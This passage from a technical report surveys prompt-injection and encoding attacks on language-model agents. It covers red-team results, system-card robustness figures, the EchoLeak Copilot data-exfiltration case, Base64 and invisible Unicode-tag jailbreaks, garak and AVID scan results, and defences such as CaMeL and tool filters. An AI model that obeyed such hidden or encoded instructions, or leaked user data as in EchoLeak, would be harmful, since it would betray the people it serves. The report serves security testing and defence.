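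Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. But other features of the design lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the test of concealment, so an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would have done better than its 8.5% rate. A more skilled attacker would also have done better. In a copy of the same arena, GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The competition's rates are better read as what this group of people achieved under generous conditions.

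The researchers then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A stored collection of attacks can therefore be easy or hard to resist, depending on which models the attacks first succeeded against.

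### What the developers report

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 99.79% robust against indirect injection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96.23% against indirect injection. The success rate of indirect attacks on this test therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per query, a large improvement. But the test may favour Astra, because GPT-Red generated the attacks and OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra.

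The same card includes a harder, external test. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. That chance was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference between 8.5% and 0.21% comes from the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.21% per attempt would give about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15. The rest of the difference presumably reflects stronger attacks.

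The figures for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the card on September 22, are less certain. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives scores of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, and credits the indirect score to a blog's analysis of the card. OpenAI reports "substantial improvements" over the previous models in the text but gives the indirect percentages only in a chart. Cross also gives 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, a 4.20% attack success rate. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gave a rate of 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If both figures are right and comparable, Luna became easier to attack, contrary to what OpenAI says. OpenAI may have made the test harder, or the blog may have misread the chart, and until that is clear, Sol's 97.13% is also doubtful.

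OpenAI tested always-on agents called dots, which are powered by Astra, by sending 500 emails to each of 100 simulated inboxes. About a third of the emails were attacks, and none of these 16,600 attacks succeeded. But the test covered only 100 inboxes, so the true rate at which inboxes would be breached could still be as high as about 3%. Human testers did find weaknesses, mostly when the user had given the agent very broad permission. OpenAI changed the agent's rules on asking for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

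Anthropic's results varied widely with the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every screen-based scenario had been equally vulnerable, at least one of about 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so the model must have been much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

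Safeguards around the model can matter more than the choice of model. In tests of its Chrome extension, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The rate for the older Sonnet 4 fell from 13.8% to 2.0%, so Sonnet 4 with the safeguards resisted attacks better than Opus 4.5 without them.

Comparing attack success rates between system cards is risky. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, yet VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. This could be because the model became weaker or because the attacks improved. Attacks on its successor, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's general test, attacks on Opus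 5 succeeded in 2.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts. That figure is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5% because, according to TechFeed, Anthropic's version of the test had 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810.

### A security company's higher rates

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports that attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across its first 21 models. Its leaderboard now ranges from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells services for managing the risks of AI products, so it benefits when the risks look large, just as developers benefit when their models look safe. The table compares PromptArmor's results with the developers' for three models.

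| Test | What the rate measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Single queries | 3.77% | 0.21% | not tested |
| Gray Swan's attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 2.0%, on a different set |
| PromptArmor's test | Test cases | 33.3% | 7.6% | 10.0% |

FrontierBreach gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, adapted from the benchmark GDPval. The attackers' aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor bases the attacks on ones its researchers discovered, and advertises that they succeed more often against leading models than those in any other benchmark. Attacks chosen because they succeed will produce high success rates, so the results are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models under pressure, but they are weak evidence of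 how often an ordinary company's agent would be hijacked. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, which may also have affected the results.

Small differences between scores on the leaderboard deserve little weight. Every published score is a multiple of 1/210, which suggests only about 210 results per model. Astra's score of 7.6% has a margin of error of 3.8 points and Claude Opus 5's 10.0% has a margin of 4.2, so the test can't show which is safer. Its results do match Gray Swan's in showing that Astra is much harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

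### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs showed that the attack can work outside a test environment. They found that an outsider could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents, by sending a single email. As *EchoLeak* (2025) describes, the email contained instructions that Microsoft's injection filter did not recognise. When Copilot read the email while working for its user, the instructions made it put private information into a web address in its answer. The user's browser then contacted that address automatically to load an image, sending the information outside the company without anyone clicking on anything.

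Each step in this attack bypassed a different safeguard, and only some of those safeguards concerned the model. A scan of the model alone would have missed the automatic image loading that turned a bad answer into a data leak. Blocking the browser from contacting that address would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed every instruction in the email.

### Limiting what the agent can do

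EchoLeak shows why OWASP advises limiting in advance what a successful injection can do. The simplest such defence tested in AgentDojo is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, it chooses the tools it needs for the user's request and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, loses the tool for sending them, so it cannot follow a planted instruction to forward a message. The filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%.

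The tool filter works well when the user's task only requires reading data and the attack requires writing it. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that can send an email for the user can also send one for the attacker. The filter also fails when the choice of tools depends on what the agent reads, as with a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox. Debenedetti and colleagues add that an injection could tell an agent to wait until a later task gives it the right tools.

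CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, controls the data as well as the tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains its design, which builds on a proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a flight itinerary to their sister:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the itinerary, look up the sister's address, send the email.
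2. A separate model reads the airline's message and extracts the itinerary. It cannot call tools or give instructions to the planner.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels every piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It might allow an address from the user's contacts and block one that came from the airline's message.

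An instruction hidden in the airline's message can corrupt the itinerary, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The labels matter because an attacker may leave the plan alone and change the data in it, for example by supplying a different address for the sister. Conventional sandboxing, which limits a program to fixed permissions, would miss this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected prompt can still leak data in a plausible message. Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as blocking indirect injection deterministically, by applying fixed rules to the flow of information.

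OpenAI, by contrast, says that prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult and is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The two positions are compatible, because a program can guarantee that no email goes to an unapproved address even if nobody can predict with certainty how the model will interpret a sentence.

This approach makes the agent less useful because a plan written in advance can't adapt to what the agent discovers. Someone also has to write policies that block attackers without blocking the sister who has just changed her address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the plans' programming language, a restricted form of Python, because its flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

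Other limits depend on the user. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to give it narrow instructions and to check its requests for confirmation. Keeping the agent logged out of email prevents it from leaking messages but also from answering them. OpenAI tested confirmation requests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A policy telling the model when to ask reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The model receives this policy as text and can ignore it. A confirmation step built into the payment software would be harder to bypass, though it would interrupt the user just as often.

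No permission system would catch the hotel owner's review, because the customer asked for a recommendation and the assistant is supposed to read reviews and book hotels. Debenedetti and colleagues give almost the same example as a weakness of designs that isolate the planner, since the attacker needs to change only the result of a permitted step. A spending limit of 100 euros would stop the overpriced booking, but it would not stop the assistant from booking a bad hotel at 95 euros because of a planted review.

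## Encoded and invisible text

The filters around a language model mostly search the characters of a message, while the model can often work out what those characters stand for. Suppose the travel company has a rule that sends any message containing "refund" to an employee. In Base64, an encoding that email software uses for attachments, "refund" becomes `cmVmdW5k`. The rule doesn't match this string, so the message goes to the booking assistant, and a model that has learned Base64 can decode the word and respond to it.

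Base64 treats three letters as 24 bits, splits them into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters. Anyone can reverse these steps without a key. An encoding hides an instruction only when the component that checks the text cannot decode it but the component that acts on the text can.

### A gap in safety training

A model that refuses a harmful request in plain text may follow the same request when it is encoded in Base64. Developers first train a model on an enormous range of text, including plenty of Base64, and later use a much narrower set of examples to train it to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that a model can therefore follow instructions in forms of text in which it never learned to refuse. They called this "mismatched generalization".

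To test the idea, they encoded 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming and labelled every answer by hand. The table gives their results for Base64 and ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

| Model and notation | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
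| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

Without any encoding, the same requests succeeded at most 3% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the Base64 requests only because it couldn't decode them, and it failed on a harmless encoded request too. The weakness appeared in the more capable models, and Wei and colleagues expected it to spread as models learned more notations. They suggested that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13.

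Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they inferred their explanation from the models' behaviour, though it fits the pattern well. Developers could add Base64 to the safety training, but the results for Claude suggest that this approach has limits. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, yet for each of the 32 requests some other attack succeeded. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

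These models are now more than three years old, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the three-way labelling is still useful. A test that recorded only whether the attack succeeded would have made GPT-3.5 Turbo look much safer than GPT-4, with a pass rate of 97% against 66%, without showing that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read the question.

### Garak's encoding probes

Garak's tests do use a two-way score. Its `encoding` module has 20 classic probes, one for each notation, and they all work in much the same way:

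1. The probe takes a payload. By default, the payloads come from a general set, a set of web scripts and a list of slurs.
2. It encodes the payload.
3. It sends the result in several differently worded prompts that try to get the model to decode and repeat it.
4. A detector called `DecodeMatch` searches the answer for the exact original text. An additional detector, `DecodeApprox`, looks for a partial match.

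The notations fall into four groups, with one exception.

| Group | Notations in garak | "refund" in one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Byte encodings, which rewrite the underlying numbers | Base64, Base32, Base16, hexadecimal, ASCII85, UUencode, MIME, quoted-printable, Base2048, Ecoji | `726566756e64` (hexadecimal) |
| Letter substitutions | ROT13, Atbash, leetspeak | `ershaq` (ROT13) |
| Symbol alphabets | Morse code, Braille, the NATO spelling alphabet | Romeo Echo Foxtrot Uniform November Delta (NATO) |
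| Undisplayed Unicode characters | Tag characters, variation selectors, a binary code made of two invisible characters | Nothing visible |

Zalgo is the exception. It leaves the letters in order but adds so many accents and other marks that the text is hard for a person to read.

`DecodeApprox` often records fewer failures than `DecodeMatch`, even though one would expect a partial match to be easier to achieve than an exact one. For the NATO probe on Essential AI's rnj-1, AVID (2026) lists 82 exact matches in 256 attempts but only 7 partial ones. For hexadecimal text on the same model, it lists 95 exact matches and 124 partial ones. The partial matcher is evidently not a more lenient version of the exact one, so a percentage from these probes should be reported with the name of the detector.

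### Decoding a payload and obeying it

If a customer pastes a line of Morse code into a general-purpose assistant and asks what it means, a good assistant translates it. If the line contains an order to email the customer's contacts, it still translates the line but sends no emails. The classic probes test only the translation. Garak's documentation describes the module as encoding-based prompt injection, but the probes' stated goal is to "make the model say an encoded payload", and the detectors check only for that.

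Repeating a payload is sometimes a real failure. If an application displays the model's answers in a browser without cleaning them, a decoded web script could run there, even though an input filter would have blocked the same script in plain text. A decoded slur is a failure for most customer-service assistants. But garak also offers an ordinary English sentence as a payload, and a match on that means only that the model decoded harmless text correctly. The same applies to Microsoft's PyRIT, which copies the test.

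Garak's newer "intent" probes measure obedience instead. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* defines an intent as a behaviour that the scanner tries to bring out; whether the behaviour is acceptable depends on the system around the model. An encoding intent probe encodes a short instruction for one behaviour and tells the model in plain text to decode and follow it. A detector for that behaviour then checks the answer. Sixteen of the 20 notations have an intent version, all except MIME and the three kinds of undisplayed characters. The intent versions are off by default, so a routine scan still measures repetition.

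An intent probe also presents the encoded text as a trusted system message, so a success may be due as much to that claim as to the encoding. The quoted-printable version is a rough control because it leaves ordinary English letters unchanged, so the instruction stays readable and carries the same claim. If a model obeys this version as often as the Base64 version, the Base64 encoding has not made the attack more effective.

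NVIDIA made this change around the summer of 2026. On July 10, garak's stable documentation still listed only the classic encoding probes, and by August 26 the contents page included both intents and context-aware scanning. AVID's scans date from February and March, so all of its results for the `encoding` module count repetition. Those results are still valid measurements of decoding, but they aren't comparable with rates from the intent probes and don't show what share of hidden instructions a model obeys. Even within the classic probes, older results may not be comparable with newer ones, because garak 0.12.0 fixed a bug so that default runs would use the module's own payloads and additional detectors.

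### Strong and weak models in the AVID records

If the classic probes measure decoding, a strong model should score badly on notations it knows and well on obscure ones, and a weak model should score well on nearly everything. To check this, the table compares exact-match detector results from AVID's records for Kimi-K2, a very large model with about a trillion parameters, and gemma-3n, which Google designed to run on phones and laptops.

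| Notation | Model | Passed, of 256 | Attack success rate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | Kimi-K2 | 83 | 67.6% | AVID R0145 |
| Hexadecimal | rnj-1 | 161 | 37.1% | AVID R0659 |
| Hexadecimal | gpt-oss-20b | 238 | 7.0% | AVID R0304 |
| Hexadecimal | LFM2-24B | 248 | 3.1% | AVID R0560 |
| Base16 | gemma-3n | 242 | 5.5% | AVID R0466 |
| Base64 | gpt-oss-20b | 252 | 1.6% | AVID R0301 |
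| Base64 | LFM2-24B | 256 | 0.0% | AVID R0557 |
| Braille | Kimi-K2 | 81 | 68.4% | AVID R0143 |
| Braille | rnj-1 | 255 | 0.4% | AVID R0657 |
| Braille | gemma-3n | 256 | 0.0% | AVID R0470 |
| Morse code | rnj-1 | 234 | 8.6% | AVID R0660 |
| Morse code | gemma-3n | 255 | 0.4% | AVID R0473 |
| Morse code | LFM2-24B | 256 | 0.0% | AVID R0561 |
| Base2048 | Kimi-K2 | 256 | 0.0% | AVID R0140 |
| Base2048 | gemma-3n | 256 | 0.0% | AVID R0467 |

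Kimi-K2 repeated the payload in about two-thirds of attempts each when it was encoded in hexadecimal and Braille, but never when it was encoded in Base2048, an obscure notation that packs bytes into characters from many writing systems. With Ecoji, which uses emoji, it did so once in 256 attempts, according to AVID. The payloads presumably came from the same default sets each time, so how readily Kimi-K2 prints them can't explain a fall from 68% to zero. The obvious explanation is that it can decode Braille but not Base2048.

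The results for LFM2-24B are even stronger evidence. It was among the easiest models to hijack with typed instructions, yet it has perfect scores here on Base64 and Morse code. A model so vulnerable to plain text is unlikely to be especially resistant to Morse code.

The low rates for gpt-oss-20b on Base64 and hexadecimal are harder to interpret. The model also resisted nearly all the typed injections, so it could have refused the encoded payloads, decoded them poorly or both. A tester could check by running the same probe with ordinary English payloads. Decoding those but not the slurs and scripts would show resistance, while failing to decode either would show only that the model couldn't read the notation.

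Base16 and hexadecimal differ only in capitalization, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary between nearly identical tests. AVID records an attack success rate on rnj-1 of 37.1% for hexadecimal and 29.7% for Base16. Differences of a few points between models therefore deserve little weight. AVID's written descriptions also need some care, because they describe the whole module as injecting ASCII85 text, even in the records for Braille and Morse code.

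Why a model passes matters to a company choosing one. A model that can't read Braille can't obey instructions in Braille, but that protection lasts only until the company replaces the model with a more capable one, and the company may not think to repeat a test that the old model passed perfectly. The intent probes avoid counting harmless conversions as failures, but a model that can't decode the instruction still passes them.

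Research on whether newer models comply with encoded requests is harder to compare. *Assessing Vulnerabilities in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models Through Hex Injection (Student Abstract)*, a 2025 study, reports average success rates of 94% on Llama 3 and 3.1 and 86% on Gemma 2 in eliciting unsafe content. The prompts mixed hexadecimal with plain text and role play, so these rates do not isolate the effect of the encoding, and the models date from 2024. AVID's scans cover more recent models but measure decoding rather than compliance. Neither source establishes how often the leading commercial models of late 2026 obey encoded instructions.

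### Text that nobody can see

A line of Base64 can get past a simple filter, but a person who sees it will at least notice something odd. Invisible characters give a human reader no such warning, though a program written to check for them can find them easily.

Invisible characters exist because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also assigns numbers to characters with no shape of their own. Variation selectors, for example, change how the preceding character looks. *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* points out that there are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. Another block holds tag characters, an invisible counterpart to the ordinary alphabet. According to the Unicode standard, as quoted in Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs*, software that doesn't support tags will leave them invisible and the neighbouring text unaffected.

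Tag characters are the main concern for language models because many models read them directly as instructions, according to *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, attributes this to tag characters in the training data. *Sneaky Bits* also describes a way to represent any text with two invisible characters. Attackers use invisible characters against conventional software too, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* lists the technique as a way to get past visual inspection and basic automated analysis.

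Invisible text is especially well suited to indirect injection. The customer of the booking assistant might copy a hotel's description into the chat without knowing that it contains a hidden sentence. Asking the customer to approve the text first would not help, because the customer cannot see that sentence. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* warns that an attacker can exploit this kind of human check by getting a person to forward or approve text containing hidden instructions.

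Models can also write invisible text, so attackers can use it to extract data. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* notes that secret content can be attached to a chatbot's visible answer, and that Microsoft had fixed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot by August 2024. Other products remained vulnerable on the input side. Cyber Security News reports that researchers at FireTail found Google's Gemini passing every character, including invisible tags, straight to the model. FireTail has an interest in publicising the attack because it developed its own detection for it, but the finding is easy to check by testing whether the characters reach the model.

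Garak's `Tag` probe, named after these characters and based on a discovery by Riley Goodside, tests whether a model follows invisible instructions. The instructions are harmless requests for a set phrase, a cake recipe, the history of an English city or the identity of a television character. The detector searches for a word that a proper answer would probably contain, such as "flour" for the recipe. The probe tests obedience better than the classic encoding probes do, because a model has no reason to refuse a cake recipe for its content, and one that merely warned the user about a hidden request for a recipe would probably pass.

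AVID has results for five models:

| Model | Passed, of 32 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 32 | 0.0% |
| LFM2-24B | 32 | 0.0% |
| gemma-3n | 31 | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 21 | 34.4% |

The uncertainty is large because there were so few attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi-K2's failure rate would run from about 19% to 53%, and the true failure rate of a model with a perfect score, such as gpt-oss-20b, could be as high as 11%. One failure is too few to distinguish gemma-3n from the models that had none, but Kimi-K2 clearly does worse than the rest. Kimi-K2 also decoded hexadecimal and Braille very well, which suggests that the other models may have passed because they couldn't read the hidden text. This is the most likely explanation for LFM2-24B, which seldom resists an instruction it can read.

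### Filters that read what the model reads

The simplest defence is to remove undisplayed characters before the text reaches the model, which *ASCII Smuggler Tool* recommends for tag characters. A short program can do this reliably, without depending on the model's behaviour. A filter that removes only tag characters would miss other invisible characters, but removing every invisible character damages legitimate text. The flag emoji for Scotland contains tag characters, for example, and correct Persian spelling requires an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. A travel company with customers in many countries would have to decide which invisible characters to keep.

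A filter can decode text in a visible notation before examining it. This works for the common byte encodings, which software can recognise and reverse with little computation. It is harder with notations that the filter's developers did not anticipate, and a filter that tries too many will sometimes misread booking codes and other ordinary strings as encoded text. Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards must match the model applies here, because a filter built on a weaker model can't flag Base64 that it can't decode. Using a model as capable as the assistant would close much of that gap, but it would add the cost of running a second large model on every message.

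An application can also check the model's output. Limits on an agent's actions, such as a rule about which addresses it may email, work the same way however an attacker disguises the instruction. Written answers are harder to check because the model may encode them too. Wei and colleagues included requests for Base64 answers in their tests. Applications also need to filter invisible characters from output as much as from input.

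### Encoding as a defence

Developers can also use encodings to protect the model. In the Base64 defence, which researchers proposed in 2024, the application encodes every web page or email before giving it to the model and explains in plain text that it has done so. The model can still read the encoded content, which no longer looks like an instruction from the developer or the user. The defence depends on the model decoding the content without obeying it. The accompanying plain text presents the encoded passage as material for a task, whereas Wei and colleagues used such text in their attack to ask the model to respond to the passage as a request.

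However, models make more mistakes when they work from encoded text. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to recover the lost accuracy by asking the model three times. The model receives the outside text once in plain form, once in Base64 and once in a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places. For classification tasks, the application adds up each label's probabilities from the three runs and picks the label with the highest total. For free-form answers, the application sends the model all three responses in a fourth prompt and requests a final one.

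The table shows their results for GPT-4o. The attack columns give the share of attacks that succeeded when the outside text was an email, a table or a news article. The task columns give scores without an attack, and higher scores are better.

| Defence | Emails | Tables | News articles | Multilingual maths | Academic questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 53.1 | 79.9 | 49.6 |
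| Base64 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.2 | 64.9 | 14.1 |
| Caesar cipher | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 14.2 | 48.5 | 7.3 |
| Mixture | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 52.0 | 75.5 | 44.9 |

Base64 alone blocked most of the attacks but left GPT-4o almost unable to solve maths problems, while the mixture blocked slightly more and preserved almost all of that ability. On a fourth set of attacks, involving code, all three encoding defences reduced the success rate from 7.6% to zero. The mixture's security advantage is less consistent on other models. On GPT-4, the Caesar cipher alone did better than the mixture on three of the four sets, and on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, Base64 alone did better on all three sets that Zhang and colleagues tried. The main argument for the mixture is therefore accuracy. Its cost was 3.46 times that of using no defence, compared with 1.31 times for Base64, though an application can run the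 three prompts at the same time to limit the delay.

One of the three copies is still plain text, so an injection can take over the answer to that copy as easily as before. When the application adds up probabilities, the two encoded copies can outweigh it. In free-form tasks, the corrupted answer goes into the final prompt, and only the model's judgement keeps it out of the result. The low rates in the table suggest that this judgement was usually good, but the 50 types of attack came from a 2023 benchmark that predates the defence, so none was designed to defeat it.

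Zhang and colleagues also tried Morse code, which made the text too long, and Atbash, Base32 and Base58, which the models decoded too poorly. A model that decodes Base64 better than GPT-4o should lose less accuracy under the single-encoding defence, which needs less computation than the mixture. The mixture might then be unnecessary. However, the ability to decode Base64 also allowed GPT-4 to answer harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode, so a developer would need to measure the attack success rate again for each new model.

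## Malware test signatures and requests for malicious code

Testers use the word "malware" for two different tests. In the first, they try to pass a test signature, a harmless standard string that security scanners flag by design, through an application. If it gets through, that suggests nothing is scanning the application's output. In the second, they ask the model to write malicious code. A model that complies may also help a criminal. Garak tags both kinds of probe as "badcode", so readers need to check which test produced a malware figure.

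### Test signatures for antivirus and spam software

Testing an antivirus program with a real virus is dangerous. *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), compares it to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR therefore worked with other researchers on a harmless file that antivirus products would treat as a virus. Before that, most vendors had their own test files, which other vendors' products did not detect.

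The EICAR file consists of 68 printable characters that anyone can type into a text editor. It contains no viral code, and when it runs on the old DOS operating system, it only prints a short message. Scanners flag it because their developers agreed to. A detection shows that the scanner is running and checking that file, but not that it would catch a real virus.

GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email, is a string that does the same job for spam filters. *The GTUBE*, a page from the makers of the open-source spam filter Apache SpamAssassin, asks developers to add a rule that triggers when the string appears in the body of a message. GTphish is a variant for phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. McAfee's version of SpamAssassin flags it specifically as a phishing email.

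### Passing a signature through an application

Garak has one probe for each of the three strings, in a module called `av_spam_scanning` (formerly `knownbadsignatures`). Each probe tries to make the model output its string, and a detector searches the response for an exact match. NeuralTrust's *Signature evaluators* describes a commercial tool that puts one of the same three signatures in the prompt and records a failure if the model repeats it.

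Suppose the travel company's booking assistant emails hotels on behalf of customers, and the company filters outgoing mail for spam. A tester asks the assistant to include GTUBE in a message to a test address. If the message arrives, the filter is missing, switched off or not checking the assistant's messages. The company should fix that, because the same gap would let through real spam if someone hijacked the assistant.

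The failure does not show that the model is dangerous, because the string is public and harmless and the model was told to print it. Garak's documentation refers to whether "the model" checks its output for viruses, but any such check would normally be in the software around the model. The documentation also limits the EICAR probe to models "expected to do antivirus scanning". A bare model has no scanner, so it normally fails, and all three probes are off by default. Even a finished product may not need every kind of scanner. Antivirus software is of little use in a chat window that only displays text, but is more useful in an assistant that creates files for customers to download.

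The EICAR probe can also fail an application whose scanner works correctly. EICAR's definition says a scanner should flag a file that consists of the 68-character test string, optionally followed by a little whitespace. A chatbot usually adds a sentence such as "Here is the test string", and an antivirus program that follows the definition need not flag the result. Garak's detector still records a failure, because it looks for the string anywhere in the answer. GTUBE doesn't have this problem, because a spam filter should recognise it anywhere in the message body.

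A pass is also ambiguous. The scanner may have blocked the string, but the model may instead have refused a request that mentioned viruses, or got one of the 68 characters wrong. Putting the signature in the prompt, as NeuralTrust does, saves the model from having to remember it. However, a filter on incoming messages might then block the prompt before it reaches the model, leaving the output untested. Testers can resolve the ambiguity by checking the scanner's log, which should contain an alert if the scanner stopped the string.

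AVID's lack of results for test signatures matters little because its garak scans covered bare models. The omission may come from the choice of probes. The example scan in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* lists nearly the same modules as AVID's and includes the requests for malicious code but not the test signatures.

### Asking for malicious code

Garak's `malwaregen` module tests whether a model will write harmful programs. Its four probes contain basic requests, each of which garak repeats for different programming languages. `TopLevel` has 2 outright requests for malware; `Payload` has 15 requests for particular malicious functions; `SubFunctions` has 7 requests for actions that are useful in malware, worded without openly malicious terms; and `Evasion` has 6 requests for ways to avoid security software.

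All four probes use a detector called `AnyCode`, which searches the response for patterns typical of programming languages. Garak counts any code as a success for the attacker. It never runs the code or checks what the code is for, so several kinds of harmless response can count as failures:

- code that doesn't work
- a harmless demonstration with the dangerous part left out
- a refusal followed by a script that helps the user protect their own computer

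The detector would also miss a plain-English explanation of how to build the program, because the response would contain no code.

Garak's developers describe the detector as "tuned for recall rather than precision". Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines recall as the share of real failures that a detector finds, and precision as the share of recorded failures that are real. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 5 contain working malicious code and 20 contain harmless code. A detector that flags all 25 has perfect recall but only 20% precision, and the reported attack success rate is 25% when the true rate is 5%. High recall suits a tester who plans to read every flagged response, but it is less suitable for comparing models, because a model that writes harmless code instead will look worse than one that refuses in a single sentence.

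Until July 2025, the detector could mistake ordinary English for code. aishwaryap (2025), in *Bug fix in python regex in malwaregen.AnyCode detector*, reported that a pattern meant to find the Python expression `sys.` also matched words such as "system", because a plain full stop in these patterns stands for any character. The detector could therefore have counted a model's refusal to help someone break into a system as a failure. NVIDIA merged the correction on July 16, and aishwaryap warned that attack success rates would change. A month earlier, Krishna and colleagues had published malware rates of 65.5% for reasoning models and 84.4% for the others, and this error may have inflated both.

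### What AVID's malware scores show

AVID's 2026 scans, which came well after the correction, include 24 `malwaregen` records, four for each of six models. In one of them, Kimi-K2 passed the `SubFunctions` probe in 44 of 56 attempts (AVID, 2026). The table lists five others.

| Probe | Model | Passed | Attack success rate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Payload` | gemma-3n | 118 of 120 | 1.7% | AVID R0512 |
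| `Payload` | LFM2-24B | 105 of 120 | 12.5% | AVID R0600 |
| `Evasion` | gpt-oss-20b | 48 of 48 | 0.0% | AVID R0343 |
| `Evasion` | gemma-3n | 43 of 48 | 10.4% | AVID R0511 |
| `SubFunctions` | Kimi-K2 | 44 of 56 | 21.4% | AVID R0186 |
| `SubFunctions` | gemma-3n | 40 of 56 | 28.6% | AVID R0513 |

When a request named a malicious function, gemma-3n wrote code in fewer than 2% of attempts, but it did so in more than a quarter when the request avoided such terms. The model may react to suspicious words and miss the purpose behind a request. But system administrators and security teams have legitimate reasons to ask for some of the same things, and the prompts include no information about who is asking. The requests with the highest failure rates in the table are therefore the ones for which writing the code is least clearly a failure.

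The totals are also less informative than they seem. Each is eight times the number of basic requests in the probe, which suggests that each request was made in eight programming languages, with one response per prompt. The 56 attempts in `SubFunctions` would then be seven requests in eight languages. A model that accepts a request in one language will probably accept it in another, so the attempts aren't independent. LFM2-24B's 15 failures on `Payload` might come from two requests that it accepted in nearly every language or from 15 that it accepted once each. Kimi-K2 and gemma-3n differ by only four responses on `SubFunctions`, too few to rank them.

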